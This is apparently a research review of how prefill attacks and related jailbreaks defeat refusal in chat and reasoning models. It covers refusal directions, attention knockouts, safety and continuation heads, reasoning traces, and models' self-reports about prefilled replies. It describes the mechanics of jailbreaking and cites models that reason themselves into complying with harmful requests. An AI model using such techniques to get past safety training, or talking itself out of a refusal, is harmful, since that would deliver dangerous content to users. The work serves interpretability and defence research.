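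Another of Kwon's experiments shows that where a direction is measured also matters. Kwon used the noncommittal prefill to compute a refusal direction, which separates refused from answered requests at the point of decision. Its cosine similarity with the harm direction was only 0.06 in absolute value, so moving the state along one barely moves it along the other. Yet adding the refusal direction under the full prefill restored at most 7% of refusals. A direction that separates refusal from compliance before the response is under way doesn't necessarily redirect the response afterwards.

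The two results may also conflict less than they appear to in the figures. Kwon's appendix describes adding d over the same stretches as in the earlier position test, which included the prefill. If d was added to the prefilled tokens too, the experiments differ in where the vector was added as well as in which vector was used. Repeating both on the same generated tokens, with vectors of equal length, would settle whether the results conflict.

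### Blocking attention to the prefill

All these experiments add something to the model's states. An attention knockout instead removes a connection, so it tests more directly what the prefill itself contributes.

Kwon blocked the connections from roughly the first nine generated tokens to the prefilled tokens, in every layer and attention head. On average the prefill received about 8% of the attention, so blocking it multiplies each remaining token's share by 1/0.92, an increase of about 9%.

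For the control, Kwon instead blocked the same number of tokens from the prompt, choosing ones that together received about as much attention as the prefill. The table gives the results for 100 harmful requests. An automated rule measured harmful content by checking for step-by-step instructions.

| Attention blocked | Refusal | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| Early tokens to the prefill | 24% | 18% |
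| Early tokens to the prefill, at half strength | 3% | 49% |
| Later tokens to the prefill | 4% | 53% |
| All response tokens to the prefill | 29% | 3% |
| Early tokens to matched prompt tokens | 1% | 50% |

In a paired comparison, blocking early attention to the prefill raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points more than the control did (95% confidence interval 12 to 30). With this attention blocked, the model refused only one of 24 harmless requests. The results for Phi-3-mini were almost identical, as it refused 25% of the time with the attention blocked and 1% of the time under the control.

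The control's weakness is that blocking attention to prompt tokens, which may include words of the request, could remove some of the model's evidence of harm. The refusal figures can't show such a loss because refusal started at 3% and had almost no room to fall. The harmful-content figures are more reassuring, because the control left the harmful answers essentially unchanged.

The more important result, in the last column, is that harmful instructions almost disappeared when Kwon blocked the prefill throughout the response, but the model refused less than a third of the time. The automated rule didn't classify most of the other replies as harmful instructions, but it misses some harmful prose, so not all of these replies were safe. Even so, blocking the prefill mainly disrupted the harmful answer and only sometimes led the model to refuse.

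### What the knockout cannot reach

Kwon's knockout blocks attention only from generated tokens, so it can't change the first generated word, which the model predicts before any of those tokens exist. The knockout therefore tests whether the prefill keeps influencing the response, but not how the prefill starts it.

This limit helps explain why refusal recovered so little. When attention to the prefill is blocked in every layer for the whole response, almost no information about the prefill reaches later tokens. The main exception comes through the first generated word, which the prefill still influenced. After that, the model is working from the request, an assistant header and a reply that already begins with a word suited to a willing answer. It refused 29% of the time, although it would have refused nearly every request without a prefill.

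Kwon takes the remaining compliance as a sign that the model's decision is spread over several redundant pathways. That may be true, but one surviving word could account for much of the compliance. This is plausible because a model's refusals depend heavily on how the reply opens, as Qi and colleagues showed in their work on shallow alignment. One way to test it would be to keep the knockout and replace the surviving word with one that fits a refusal equally well.

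### Suppression or ordinary continuation

Two explanations fit the partial return of refusal. The prefill might switch off a mechanism that turns the harm signal into a refusal, and blocking the prefill would let the mechanism work again. Kwon calls this active suppression. Or the mechanism might still be working, but have less effect on the output than the prefill, which makes a continuation that fits it more likely, as any earlier text does. Kwon calls this passive conditioning.

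Refusal can return when the prefill's influence is removed even if the prefill never suppressed it, so its return doesn't show which explanation is correct. Suppose the model has only two options for its next word, one that refuses and one that complies. The request gives the refusing word a score of 2, and the prefill gives the complying word a score of 6. The softmax function turns these scores into a 2% chance of refusing. If removing the prefill's influence lowers the complying word's score to 1, the chance of refusing rises to 73%, even though the refusing word's score is still 2.

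To distinguish between the explanations, Kwon ran the same knockout on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training. If the prefill works by suppressing a mechanism that safety training creates, blocking it should not affect the base model's harmful answers, because the base model has no such mechanism. If the prefill works as ordinary context, blocking it should disrupt the base model's answers too. Kwon measured harmful content, which both kinds of model can produce.

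| Model | No knockout | Early knockout | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The knockout disrupted the base models' answers in much the same way as the chat model's. It removed 65% of the harmful content in the chat model, 61% in the small base model and 56% in the larger one. Blocking only later attention had little or no effect in either base model. Safety training is therefore not needed to explain why harmful answers depend on the prefill. It mainly affects what the model does without the prefill's influence, since the chat model sometimes refuses while the base models drift into other text.

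This fits the tendency that Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency, which a model can follow without any special response to danger.

### How clean the base model is

The comparison assumes that the base model has no refusal mechanism for the prefill to suppress, which is doubtful. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and found that the models refused 48% of them on average. Commenters pointed out that Qwen2's developers had included instruction data in its initial training. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 direct requests. Neither study tested the exact models in Kwon's experiment.

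Base models may also represent harm. Arditi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions and found that harmful requests produced states similar to the refusal direction in both, while harmless requests did not. They suggest that safety training uses an existing direction. A prefill could therefore suppress a harm signal even in a base model, in principle. This makes the knockout result stronger evidence against suppression introduced by safety training than against suppression of any kind.

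Measuring how blocking the prefill affects harmless answers would avoid the problem, because there is no harm signal to suppress. If the prefill acts as ordinary context, blocking it should disrupt these answers too. Kwon applied the knockout to harmless requests but reports only how often the model refused them, not whether its answers still made sense as answers. If harmless recipes and letters stopped making sense as often as harmful instructions did, the case for ordinary continuation would be much stronger.

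### A small pull towards refusal

Safety training does leave some trace in these experiments. To measure it, Kwon looked at the probabilities behind each early word, before and after the knockout, in the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the complying word becomes less likely, the lost probability has to go to other words. Kwon calculated how much of it went to words that open a refusal:

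concentration = (rise in refusal probability) / (fall in compliance probability)

The concentration was 0.24 in the chat model, meaning that about a quarter of the probability that left the complying word moved to refusal. In the base model, it was 0.03. This also eases the worry that the base model's harmful answers disappeared because a hidden tendency to refuse had returned. In that case its concentration should have been higher, unless it refused in words that Kwon's list didn't include.

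The eightfold ratio overstates the pull. The complying word lost 5.6 percentage points in the chat model and 17 in the base model. Multiplying these losses by the concentrations gives a rise in refusal probability of about 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. These are averages over the early words, and a small rise at one word can redirect a whole reply, so an average rise of 1.3 points can accompany a 21-point rise in refusals.

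According to Kwon, the leftover pull could be a suppressed safety mechanism recovering, or a standing tendency to refuse that becomes visible when the competition weakens, as in the example with scores of 2 and 6. The concentration would be positive in both cases. The base-model result makes continuation the main explanation for the harmful answers, but it doesn't rule out a small amount of suppression.

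Kwon also tested whether refusal is suppressed in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Removing the prefill's average effect on the MLPs restored 47% of refusals in the chat model, but this could just mean that the MLP outputs contained information about refusing. A stricter test kept the harmful response in place and changed only the inputs to the early tokens' MLPs, replacing them with those they would have received with the prefill blocked. The probability of the complying word fell by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 for the controls. Hardly any of the lost probability went to refusal in either model. The MLPs therefore seem to help the model continue its text, with or without safety training, and the small pull towards refusal must arise somewhere else.

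### How well the findings hold up

Blocking early attention to the prefill removes harmful content more reliably than it restores refusal. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests under the prefill, and blocking early attention lowered that to 20%. Harmful content fell from 16% to 0%, compared with 23% under the matched control. Kwon interprets this as further support for ordinary continuation, with refusal as a fallback that varies between models. That interpretation is reasonable, but the rise in refusal from 3% to 24% comes from two small models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters.

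The harm direction restored refusal for 50% of requests when the program always chose the most probable word, but for only 21% in a matching run that drew words at random. Most chat services draw words at random, so the 50% figure overstates how well this intervention would work in practice.

Kwon's results are also limited because the study detects refusals by looking for stock phrases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) avoids this method because it undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, and the size of the undercount depends on each model's style. An intervention can also change a model's style. Kwon read some of the replies that the harm direction had not turned into refusals and found that most were evasive and contained nothing harmful, so the 48% probably understates the share of safe replies. For the knockout and the refusing state,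 the separate count of harmful content fell as refusals rose, so the phrase list probably did not create those effects.

All of these experiments come from one independent researcher, and no one else appears to have replicated them by early December 2026. Kwon published the code, fixed the plan and criteria for the knockout before running it, and reports many results that failed their own controls. This makes the individual measurements more credible, but another group might still choose different prompts, scoring or layers at which to intervene.

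### Attention heads that compete

The closest account from another group is *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same contest in individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. In the attack it studies, a short text that invites continuation follows the user's message instead of sitting inside it, so it works much like a prefill. The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

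To find the attention heads that influenced refusal, the researchers took a run in which the model refused and replaced each head's output, one at a time, with its output from a run in which the attack worked. They then switched off the most influential heads during the attack. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded against Llama 16.0% of the time. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

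The labels are partly circular, because Deng and colleagues define the heads by their effect on the attack and then confirm that they affect it, though a control with random heads gives the labels some support. On another set of requests, strengthening the safety heads and counteracting the continuation heads reduced the attack's success rate on Llama from 26% to 11%, whereas intervening on random heads reduced it only to 24%.

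Kwon found no such heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where switching off any single attention head left refusal unchanged. But Kwon tested the model without an attack, when it refused every request, so removing one head could easily make no difference. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the attack sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and a small change toward or away from refusal could alter the result.

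The safety heads may have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues used the reply inversion task, in which a model should answer "Certainly" if a request is harmful and "No" if it is not. Switching off Llama's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so those heads help to recognise harm. In Qwen, switching them off changed nothing, but strengthening them fivefold reduced the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, presumably because the heads push the model towards answering "No". This matches the pull towards refusal that Kwon measured in a smaller Qwen model.

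The two sets of heads can compete without suppressing each other, since each can independently add to the scores of different words. Deng and colleagues trace the continuation side of this competition to the model's original training on next-word prediction, which agrees with Kwon's base-model result. They did not test base models, so we don't know whether the same heads already promote continuation there. Reasoning models may differ, since some have attention heads that appear to suppress refusal.

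### Similar contests without a prefill

In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced a similar conflict between continuing and refusing, word by word, in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The attack disguised the subject of a harmful request, so the model detected it only after starting to answer. At that point, features (components of the model's activity with an identifiable meaning) that represent the dangerous request were about 80% as active as they are for an undisguised request, but the model had only about a 5% chance of stopping to refuse.

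Once the model was further into a sentence, it was very likely to finish it and then refuse. The researchers found that the refusal arose when features for harmful requests combined with features that mark a new sentence. They conclude that grammar and consistency with the text already written can hold a refusal back. They studied one attack on one prompt, and their method doesn't explain how attention contributes, but the result is direct evidence that a model can continue while its internal signal of harm is strong. It also offers another reason why Kwon's late interventions did so little, since few sentences end between the eighth and eighteenth words of a reply.

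Choi and a co-author at KAIST describe a similar effect in a 2025 workshop paper, in which the prompt itself stops in the middle of a harmful sentence. A representation of refusal becomes active, but the model finishes the sentence first.

The commitment can be shorter than a sentence. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied questions about dangerous knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B often refuses when open-ended but almost always answers when multiple choice. For questions the model would usually refuse, they switched off the ten attention heads that contribute most to the answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a word that opens a refusal rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Switching off random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

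The refusing word's probability was bound to rise somewhat, because the probability taken from the letter is redistributed among the other words. If every other word had gained in proportion, the refusing word would have reached only about 0.011. The rest of the increase suggests that the model already had a tendency to refuse, which the answer format had been outweighing, as in Kwon's chat model. Epifantsev and colleagues describe the format as suppressing refusal, but without a base model for comparison their result fits simple competition just as well.

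### Whether attention drifts away from the request

Another explanation for jailbreaks is that the model attends less to the harmful words. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that as an attacker improves an adversarial suffix step by step, the model attends less to the unsafe part of the request. A prefill could have a similar effect, since its tokens also take up a share of the model's attention.

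Kwon's knockout suggests that the request losing attention to the prefill is not the main problem. Blocking the prefill gave each remaining token only about 9% more attention on average, so the request gained little. The matched control freed about as much attention for the tokens it didn't block, and it restored no refusals. However, the prefill may take most of the attention in some individual heads, which the average would not show, and the control may have blocked part of the request. A direct test would increase attention to the harmful words without changing the prefill's share.

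## Reasoning models and prefilled chains of thought

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Special tokens mark off this text, the reasoning trace, and a few closing tokens separate it from the answer. If x is the request, t the trace and y the answer, then

P(t, y | x) = P(t | x) × P(y | x, t)

The second factor has the same form as the probability of a reply after a prefill. Hundreds or thousands of tokens may separate the request from the first word of the answer. The model wrote these tokens itself, but it continues from them as it would from anyone else's text. A trace that plans a harmful answer could therefore make that answer more likely, as the prefill "Sure, here is" does, and a trace that argues for refusing could make it less likely.

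The outcome could be settled at the end of the prompt, during the trace or at the closing tokens. Researchers have found some evidence for each.

### How much the trace decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the outcome depends on which trace the model writes or is settled before the reasoning begins. They used 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, the model wrote five traces and then five answers from each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table compares the average standard deviation of the scores for all 25 answers to a request with the average for the five answers that share a trace.

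| Model | All answers to a request | Answers that share a trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages can overstate the influence of the trace. Suppose a model refuses in 24 of 25 answers and complies once by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Within traces, it is 0.4 for the trace with the compliant answer and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. The spread falls by more than half even though the trace made no difference. Chance could explain part of the drop in the first three models, but not GPT-OSS-20B's fifteenfold drop.

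Clearer evidence comes from individual requests that the model refused with some traces and complied with others, while its answers to any one trace nearly always agreed. If each answer were a coin toss, all five answers to one trace would agree one time in 16, and this would happen for all five traces about once in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied 32 of these requests in each of two models.

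They cut the traces for these requests after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was often settled after a single sentence, and two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to consistently different outcomes. The pattern largely carried over to the Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. This resembles shallow alignment, except that the outcome depends largely on the first sentence of the trace instead of the first words of the reply. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

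Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one's traces may teach it the form of deliberation without the function. GPT-OSS-20B was instead trained with reinforcement learning that included reasoning about safety policies. But the two models also differ in size and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The 32 requests also aren't typical, because the researchers chose ones where the model's response depended on the trace.

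### An outcome that is readable before the reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained linear probes on the last-layer hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Across Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, the AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and compliant answers equal weight, ranged from 76% to 88%. A classifier given only the first token did little or no better than chance, so the hidden state contained predictive information that the token itself did not.

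Probes on earlier tokens predicted the outcome poorly for most of the request, but much better near the end of the prompt. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that chat models' hidden states at the last template token cluster by whether the model refuses.

To see how much the trace adds, Ri and colleagues cut traces at several points and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse, and averaged it over traces. The measure reaches its maximum of 1 when the answers are evenly split, and would average 0.875 if each answer were decided by a coin toss. After only 20% of the trace, it was below 0.2 in every model. A value of 0.2 would result if about one answer in 19 differed from the rest, or if a fifth of the traces had evenly split answers and the others had no disagreement.

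Reasoning traces often look like deliberation about whether to comply. Ri and colleagues labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, and found that 15% to 34% of traces changed direction at least once. They then sampled 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed on whether to refuse. The changes that did have a significant effect nearly always shifted the answers in the direction the text suggested.

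*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) describes models that recognise harmful intent in a request, then override that judgment in later reasoning steps and comply. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, observed something similar in models after training on only mathematics or code. Those models invented innocent assumptions about the user. In these cases, the written argument may cause the compliance, or it may come after the outcome is settled. Sampling answers before and after the argument would show which.

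### Readable early but not fixed early

The two sets of results are compatible because predicting an answer is different from intervening on what causes it. Suppose the state at the end of the prompt leads the model to write a refusing trace 90% of the time, and the answer agrees with the trace 99% of the time. The model will then refuse about 89% of the time, and a probe on the early state will usually predict the answer, largely because that state predicts the trace. Yet replacing a refusing trace with a compliant one would change the answer nearly every time.

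GPT-OSS-20B seems to fit this description. Its outcomes are easy to predict at the first token and almost completely consistent once the reasoning trace is fixed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, replaced the start of the model's reasoning with text that argued for a particular decision. Arguments that a request was harmful led the model to refuse all seven harmless requests. Arguments in the other direction changed its decision on six of ten harmful requests, and on five of the same ten in a repeat. These samples are tiny, but they show that the model's early state doesn't determine the outcome.

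Ordinary reasoning changes the outcome much less often. When Ri and colleagues compared each model with reasoning on and off, between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same majority outcome. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, while the other three models tended to comply more. Most traces therefore seem to preserve the model's initial tendency, although a different trace could have reversed it.

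### A refusal score that drops at the end

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal score through the whole trace. The score comes from a probe, a logistic regression on last-layer hidden states. To train it, they ran the request, trace and closing tokens through a model and recorded the hidden state at the final token, just before the answer. The positive examples were AdvBench requests that the model refused, and the negative examples were harmless UltraChat requests with ordinary answers. Trained on 256 examples, the probe classified more than 95% of the validation set correctly. They then applied it to every token, starting with the request.

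In poorly aligned models, including the distilled Llama and Qwen models above, the score rose and then levelled off about as high as in safer models from the same families. It then fell abruptly at the closing tokens, with larger drops in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse more reliably, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse throughout their reasoning and that something suppresses this intention at the end.

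The drop itself is weak evidence for that conclusion. The probe was trained to predict refusal at the last closing token, so an accurate probe will give a low score there whenever the model is about to answer a harmful request, whatever led the model to comply.

The high score during the reasoning is more informative but harder to interpret. All the refused examples were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless, so the probe could have learned to detect harm, refusal or both. Midway through a trace about a dangerous subject, a high score may mean only that the model still represents the harm. The score could then drop at the end even if the harm signal stayed the same, because the model's internal state at that point also reflects the decision to answer. A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would separate the two possibilities.

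Ri and colleagues' measurements give some support to this reading. They measured how far apart the average states were for traces that ended in refusal and traces that ended in compliance, relative to the variation within each group. The separation was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end. If the middle tokens clearly encoded an intention to refuse or comply, we'd expect better separation there. But the middle tokens also vary more from trace to trace, which lowers this measure even if a probe could still predict the outcome.

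### A drop at the beginning instead

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop at the other end of the trace in the same two distilled models, and in a larger Qwen one. They took refusal vectors from attention heads in ordinary chat models of the same families. For token i, the score is the average projection onto these vectors over the L layers:

S(i) = (1/L) × Σ h(i, l) · v(l)

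The reasoning and chat models had broadly similar scores over the prompt, but at the first generated token the reasoning models' scores dropped sharply while the chat models' stayed high.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues, because the vectors probably measure different things. A chat model that is going to refuse starts the refusal with its first word, whereas a reasoning model starts with a trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that most traces open with an agreeable word even when the model later refuses. A vector that represents writing a refusal should therefore fall at this point whether or not the model later refuses.

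Adding a refusal direction at that first position did, however, reduce the share of harmful answers from 49.2% to 15.0% in the distilled Qwen-7B and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the distilled Llama-8B. Prefilling the trace with a few safety-related words had a similar effect. These results show that the start of the trace is a good place to intervene, but they don't show that the drop in the score causes the harmful answers.

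| Study | What it tracks | Where the change occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Final answers after part of the trace | Early in the distilled Llama, gradually in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Ri and colleagues | Final answers, and a probe for them | Mostly readable at the first token, mostly settled after 20% of the trace |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | Projection onto chat models' refusal vectors | At the first token of the trace |
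| Yin and colleagues | Probe trained at the last closing token | At the closing tokens |

The studies that sample final answers are better evidence of when the outcome is settled, because they don't depend on what a vector represents. In those studies, the outcome is usually settled well before the closing tokens. The drop that Yin and colleagues found may therefore be the point where their probe detects a decision made earlier.

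### Whether the heads suppress refusal

Yin and colleagues trace the drop to particular attention heads. For each head, they calculated what its output alone would add to the hidden state at the closing tokens, Δh, and applied the probe's weights w and constant b:

head score = w · Δh + b

A small share of the heads strongly lowered the refusal score, and Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads. Switching off the top 3% reduced harmful answers to below 10%. Without any intervention, the study's two distilled models gave harmful answers 19% to 38% of the time, depending on the model and test set.

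This is good evidence that the heads help the model comply. Active suppression is a stronger claim, because the heads would have to respond to the harm signal or the tendency to refuse and counteract it. A head could also lower the score by carrying the trace's answer plan to the closing tokens, or by helping the model switch from reasoning to answering. As with blocking attention to a prefill, refusal could return in either case.

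Yin and colleagues note that the closing tokens are the same for every request, but the drop occurs only for harmful ones. They infer that the heads must be reacting to something earlier in the text. However, the probe was trained to give harmless requests a low score, so those scores have little room to fall. A head could add the same vector in both cases and produce a visible drop only for harmful requests.

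The outcome measure is similarly ambiguous. A classifier counted harmful answers, so an evasive or incoherent answer would count as an improvement, just as a refusal would. Yin and colleagues rescaled the model's states and limited how many heads they switched off to keep its text from breaking down. Kwon's attention knockout shows why it matters to distinguish refusals from other harmless answers, since it removed harmful content from many more replies than it turned into refusals.

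When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing tokens early, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. This fits ordinary continuation well. If the trace itself makes the model more likely to answer, a shorter trace should have less effect because it gives the heads less of a plan to carry forward. The result is also consistent with suppression heads that respond to something in the trace.

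A trace can also make refusal more likely. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusal direction in the distilled Llama model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The model then complied with 39% of the requests when its original trace was kept, 70% when it had no trace, and 94% when it could write a new trace under the same intervention. With the new traces but without the intervention, it complied with 48%.

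Yang, Meier and colleagues say that the original trace actively counteracts the intervention. The trace clearly affects the outcome, but this may be only because it is text that leads up to a refusal, much as a prefilled "I cannot" made Qi and colleagues' base models refuse. The new traces would then favour compliance in the same way. The result shows that both the hidden states and the written text matter, but explaining it doesn't require a special mechanism for refusal or compliance.

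Kwon studied the first words of a reply that someone else had started, while Yin and colleagues studied the point where a model moves from its own reasoning to its answer. The suppression heads therefore don't contradict the evidence that a prefill works mainly as ordinary context in chat models. Reasoning training could have created suppression heads that chat models lack. To show this, researchers could test whether the heads lower the score more when a request is more harmful, whether switching them off leaves harmless answers intact, and whether the same heads have the same effect in the model before its reasoning training.

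### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, offers a better candidate for an active control. It prefilled GPT-OSS-120B with counterfactual reasoning traces, which differ from what the model would have written, and steered the model's hidden states along three separate vectors.

| Vector | What it represents | Effect of steering |
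|---|---|---|
| Harm | How harmful the request seems before any reasoning | Behaviour shifts smoothly, but strong steering damages general ability |
| Mismatch | Whether the reasoning fits the request | One direction leads to immediate compliance, the other to self-doubt and repetitive reasoning |
| Refusal | Whether the model refuses or complies | The model deliberates endlessly |

The refusal vector separated its two groups best, and a probe along it could predict refusal well, but pushing the model along the vector didn't produce a normal refusal. This is another reason to be cautious about inferring from a high refusal score that a model is about to refuse.

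In the study's interpretation, the mismatch vector is a gate that determines whether written reasoning overrides the model's initial sense of harm. Such a gate is closer to active control than anything in the chat-model experiments, because it affects how much the model relies on the text and not just which answer the text favours. Changing the vector and the reasoning together altered decisions that neither change altered alone, which supports this interpretation. But two interventions that push towards the same decision can cross a threshold together without one controlling the other. The loops of self-doubt also suggest that the vector may represent confidence in the reasoning more generally.

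If the gate exists, it probably matters most when someone else has written the model's reasoning. A model's own reasoning usually fits the request, so there would be little mismatch to detect. When the reasoning is prefilled, a mismatch signal could limit how much the model relies on it, and might also help the model detect tampering.

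## Whether the model can report that its response was prefilled

When a user asks the model about an answer that began with a prefill, the model might call the answer harmful, say that it didn't write the opening, or take the answer back. The model can judge the answer harmful just by reading it, but it needs some record of what it would have written itself to recognise that someone else wrote the opening. Taking the answer back may require neither that judgment nor that record, since the model can return to its usual answer without registering that anything was wrong. A harmful prefill tends to trigger all three reactions at once, so an apology doesn't show which ability produced it.

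### Asking whether the model meant it

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,085 harmful requests twice, once without a prefill and once with one. For most requests, an automated search picked a prefill to suit the request and the model, and the researchers used "Sure, here is" when the search failed. They then asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A classifier sorted the answers by whether they accepted or rejected the reply as intended.

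A model that disowned everything would reject every prefilled reply without recognising anything. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure a recognition gap:

recognition gap = P(claim | natural reply) − P(claim | prefilled reply)

The main analysis covers only the requests where the prefill changed a safety classifier's verdict on the reply. There were 456 of these for Qwen3-14B, which labeled 86.8% of its natural replies and 12.7% of its prefilled ones as its own, a gap of 74.1 percentage points.

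| Model | Natural replies claimed | Prefilled replies claimed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.5% | 6.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.2% | 27.3% | 14.0 |
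| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |

On average, the models claimed 25.3% of their prefilled replies as their own. Qwen3-4B claimed the fewest, but it also claimed very few of its natural replies, so its low rate is weak evidence that it recognized the prefills. Larger models were not reliably better at telling the two apart. The gap between the claim rates for natural and prefilled replies almost vanished in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Qwen3-32B claimed half of its prefilled replies.

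### A refusal compared with a harmful answer

The recognition gap doesn't separate the effect of authorship from that of harmfulness. When a prefill changes the safety verdict, the natural reply is usually a refusal and the prefilled reply is usually a harmful answer. A model could therefore have a very large gap by standing by every refusal and disowning every harmful answer, regardless of who wrote them. To rule this out, we would need to ask the models about harmful answers they had written without a prefill.

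The models' explanations suggest that they were mostly judging the content. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 6,767 rejections by the reason given. About half of Llama's rejections cited its policies, about half of Gemma's cited a failure of its safety protocols, and about half of Qwen's said only that it hadn't intended the reply. None of the eight categories was for claims that someone else had written the text, and only 0.4% of the rejections fell outside those categories. But the question encourages such answers because it uses the word "accident", which suggests that the model itself made a mistake.

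Nguyen and colleagues also asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill, so their gap on this question was zero. Qwen3-14B disowned most of the prefilled replies in the main analysis but denied that anyone had tampered with them. These answers are consistent if the model treats the reply as its own mistake. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B reported tampering more often after a prefill, with gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points.

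Some of the "claims" are doubtful too. The most common kind among the Qwen models (62.5% of their claims) restates the model's ethical principles. One example is a statement that the model does not create inappropriate content, which sounds more like disowning the reply than claiming it. The classifier agreed fairly well with human annotators overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the 25.3% average may still overstate how often models claim harmful text as their own.

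### Harmless text the model didn't write

If models can tell which text they wrote, they should also disown harmless text that someone else supplied. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with prefills that were as long as the harmful ones but covered unrelated topics, such as photosynthesis. The table covers all the requests, including those where the prefill did not change the verdict.

| Model | Natural replies claimed | Claimed after a harmful prefill | Claimed after a harmless prefill |
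|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

The Qwen models claimed the harmless prefilled replies as often as their natural ones, so their rejections seem to depend on whether the text is harmful. The Gemma models disowned harmless text even more often than harmful text. This doesn't necessarily show that they recognise authorship, because a paragraph on photosynthesis in reply to an unrelated request would look like an accident no matter who wrote it.

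Other experiments give better evidence that a model can compare a reply with its own earlier plans. Nguyen and colleagues took their question about intention from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey prefilled the word "bread" where it didn't belong, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey added a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

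In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for the source of such judgments in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". A system prompt told the model to report afterwards whether someone had prefilled its answer. On five such topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

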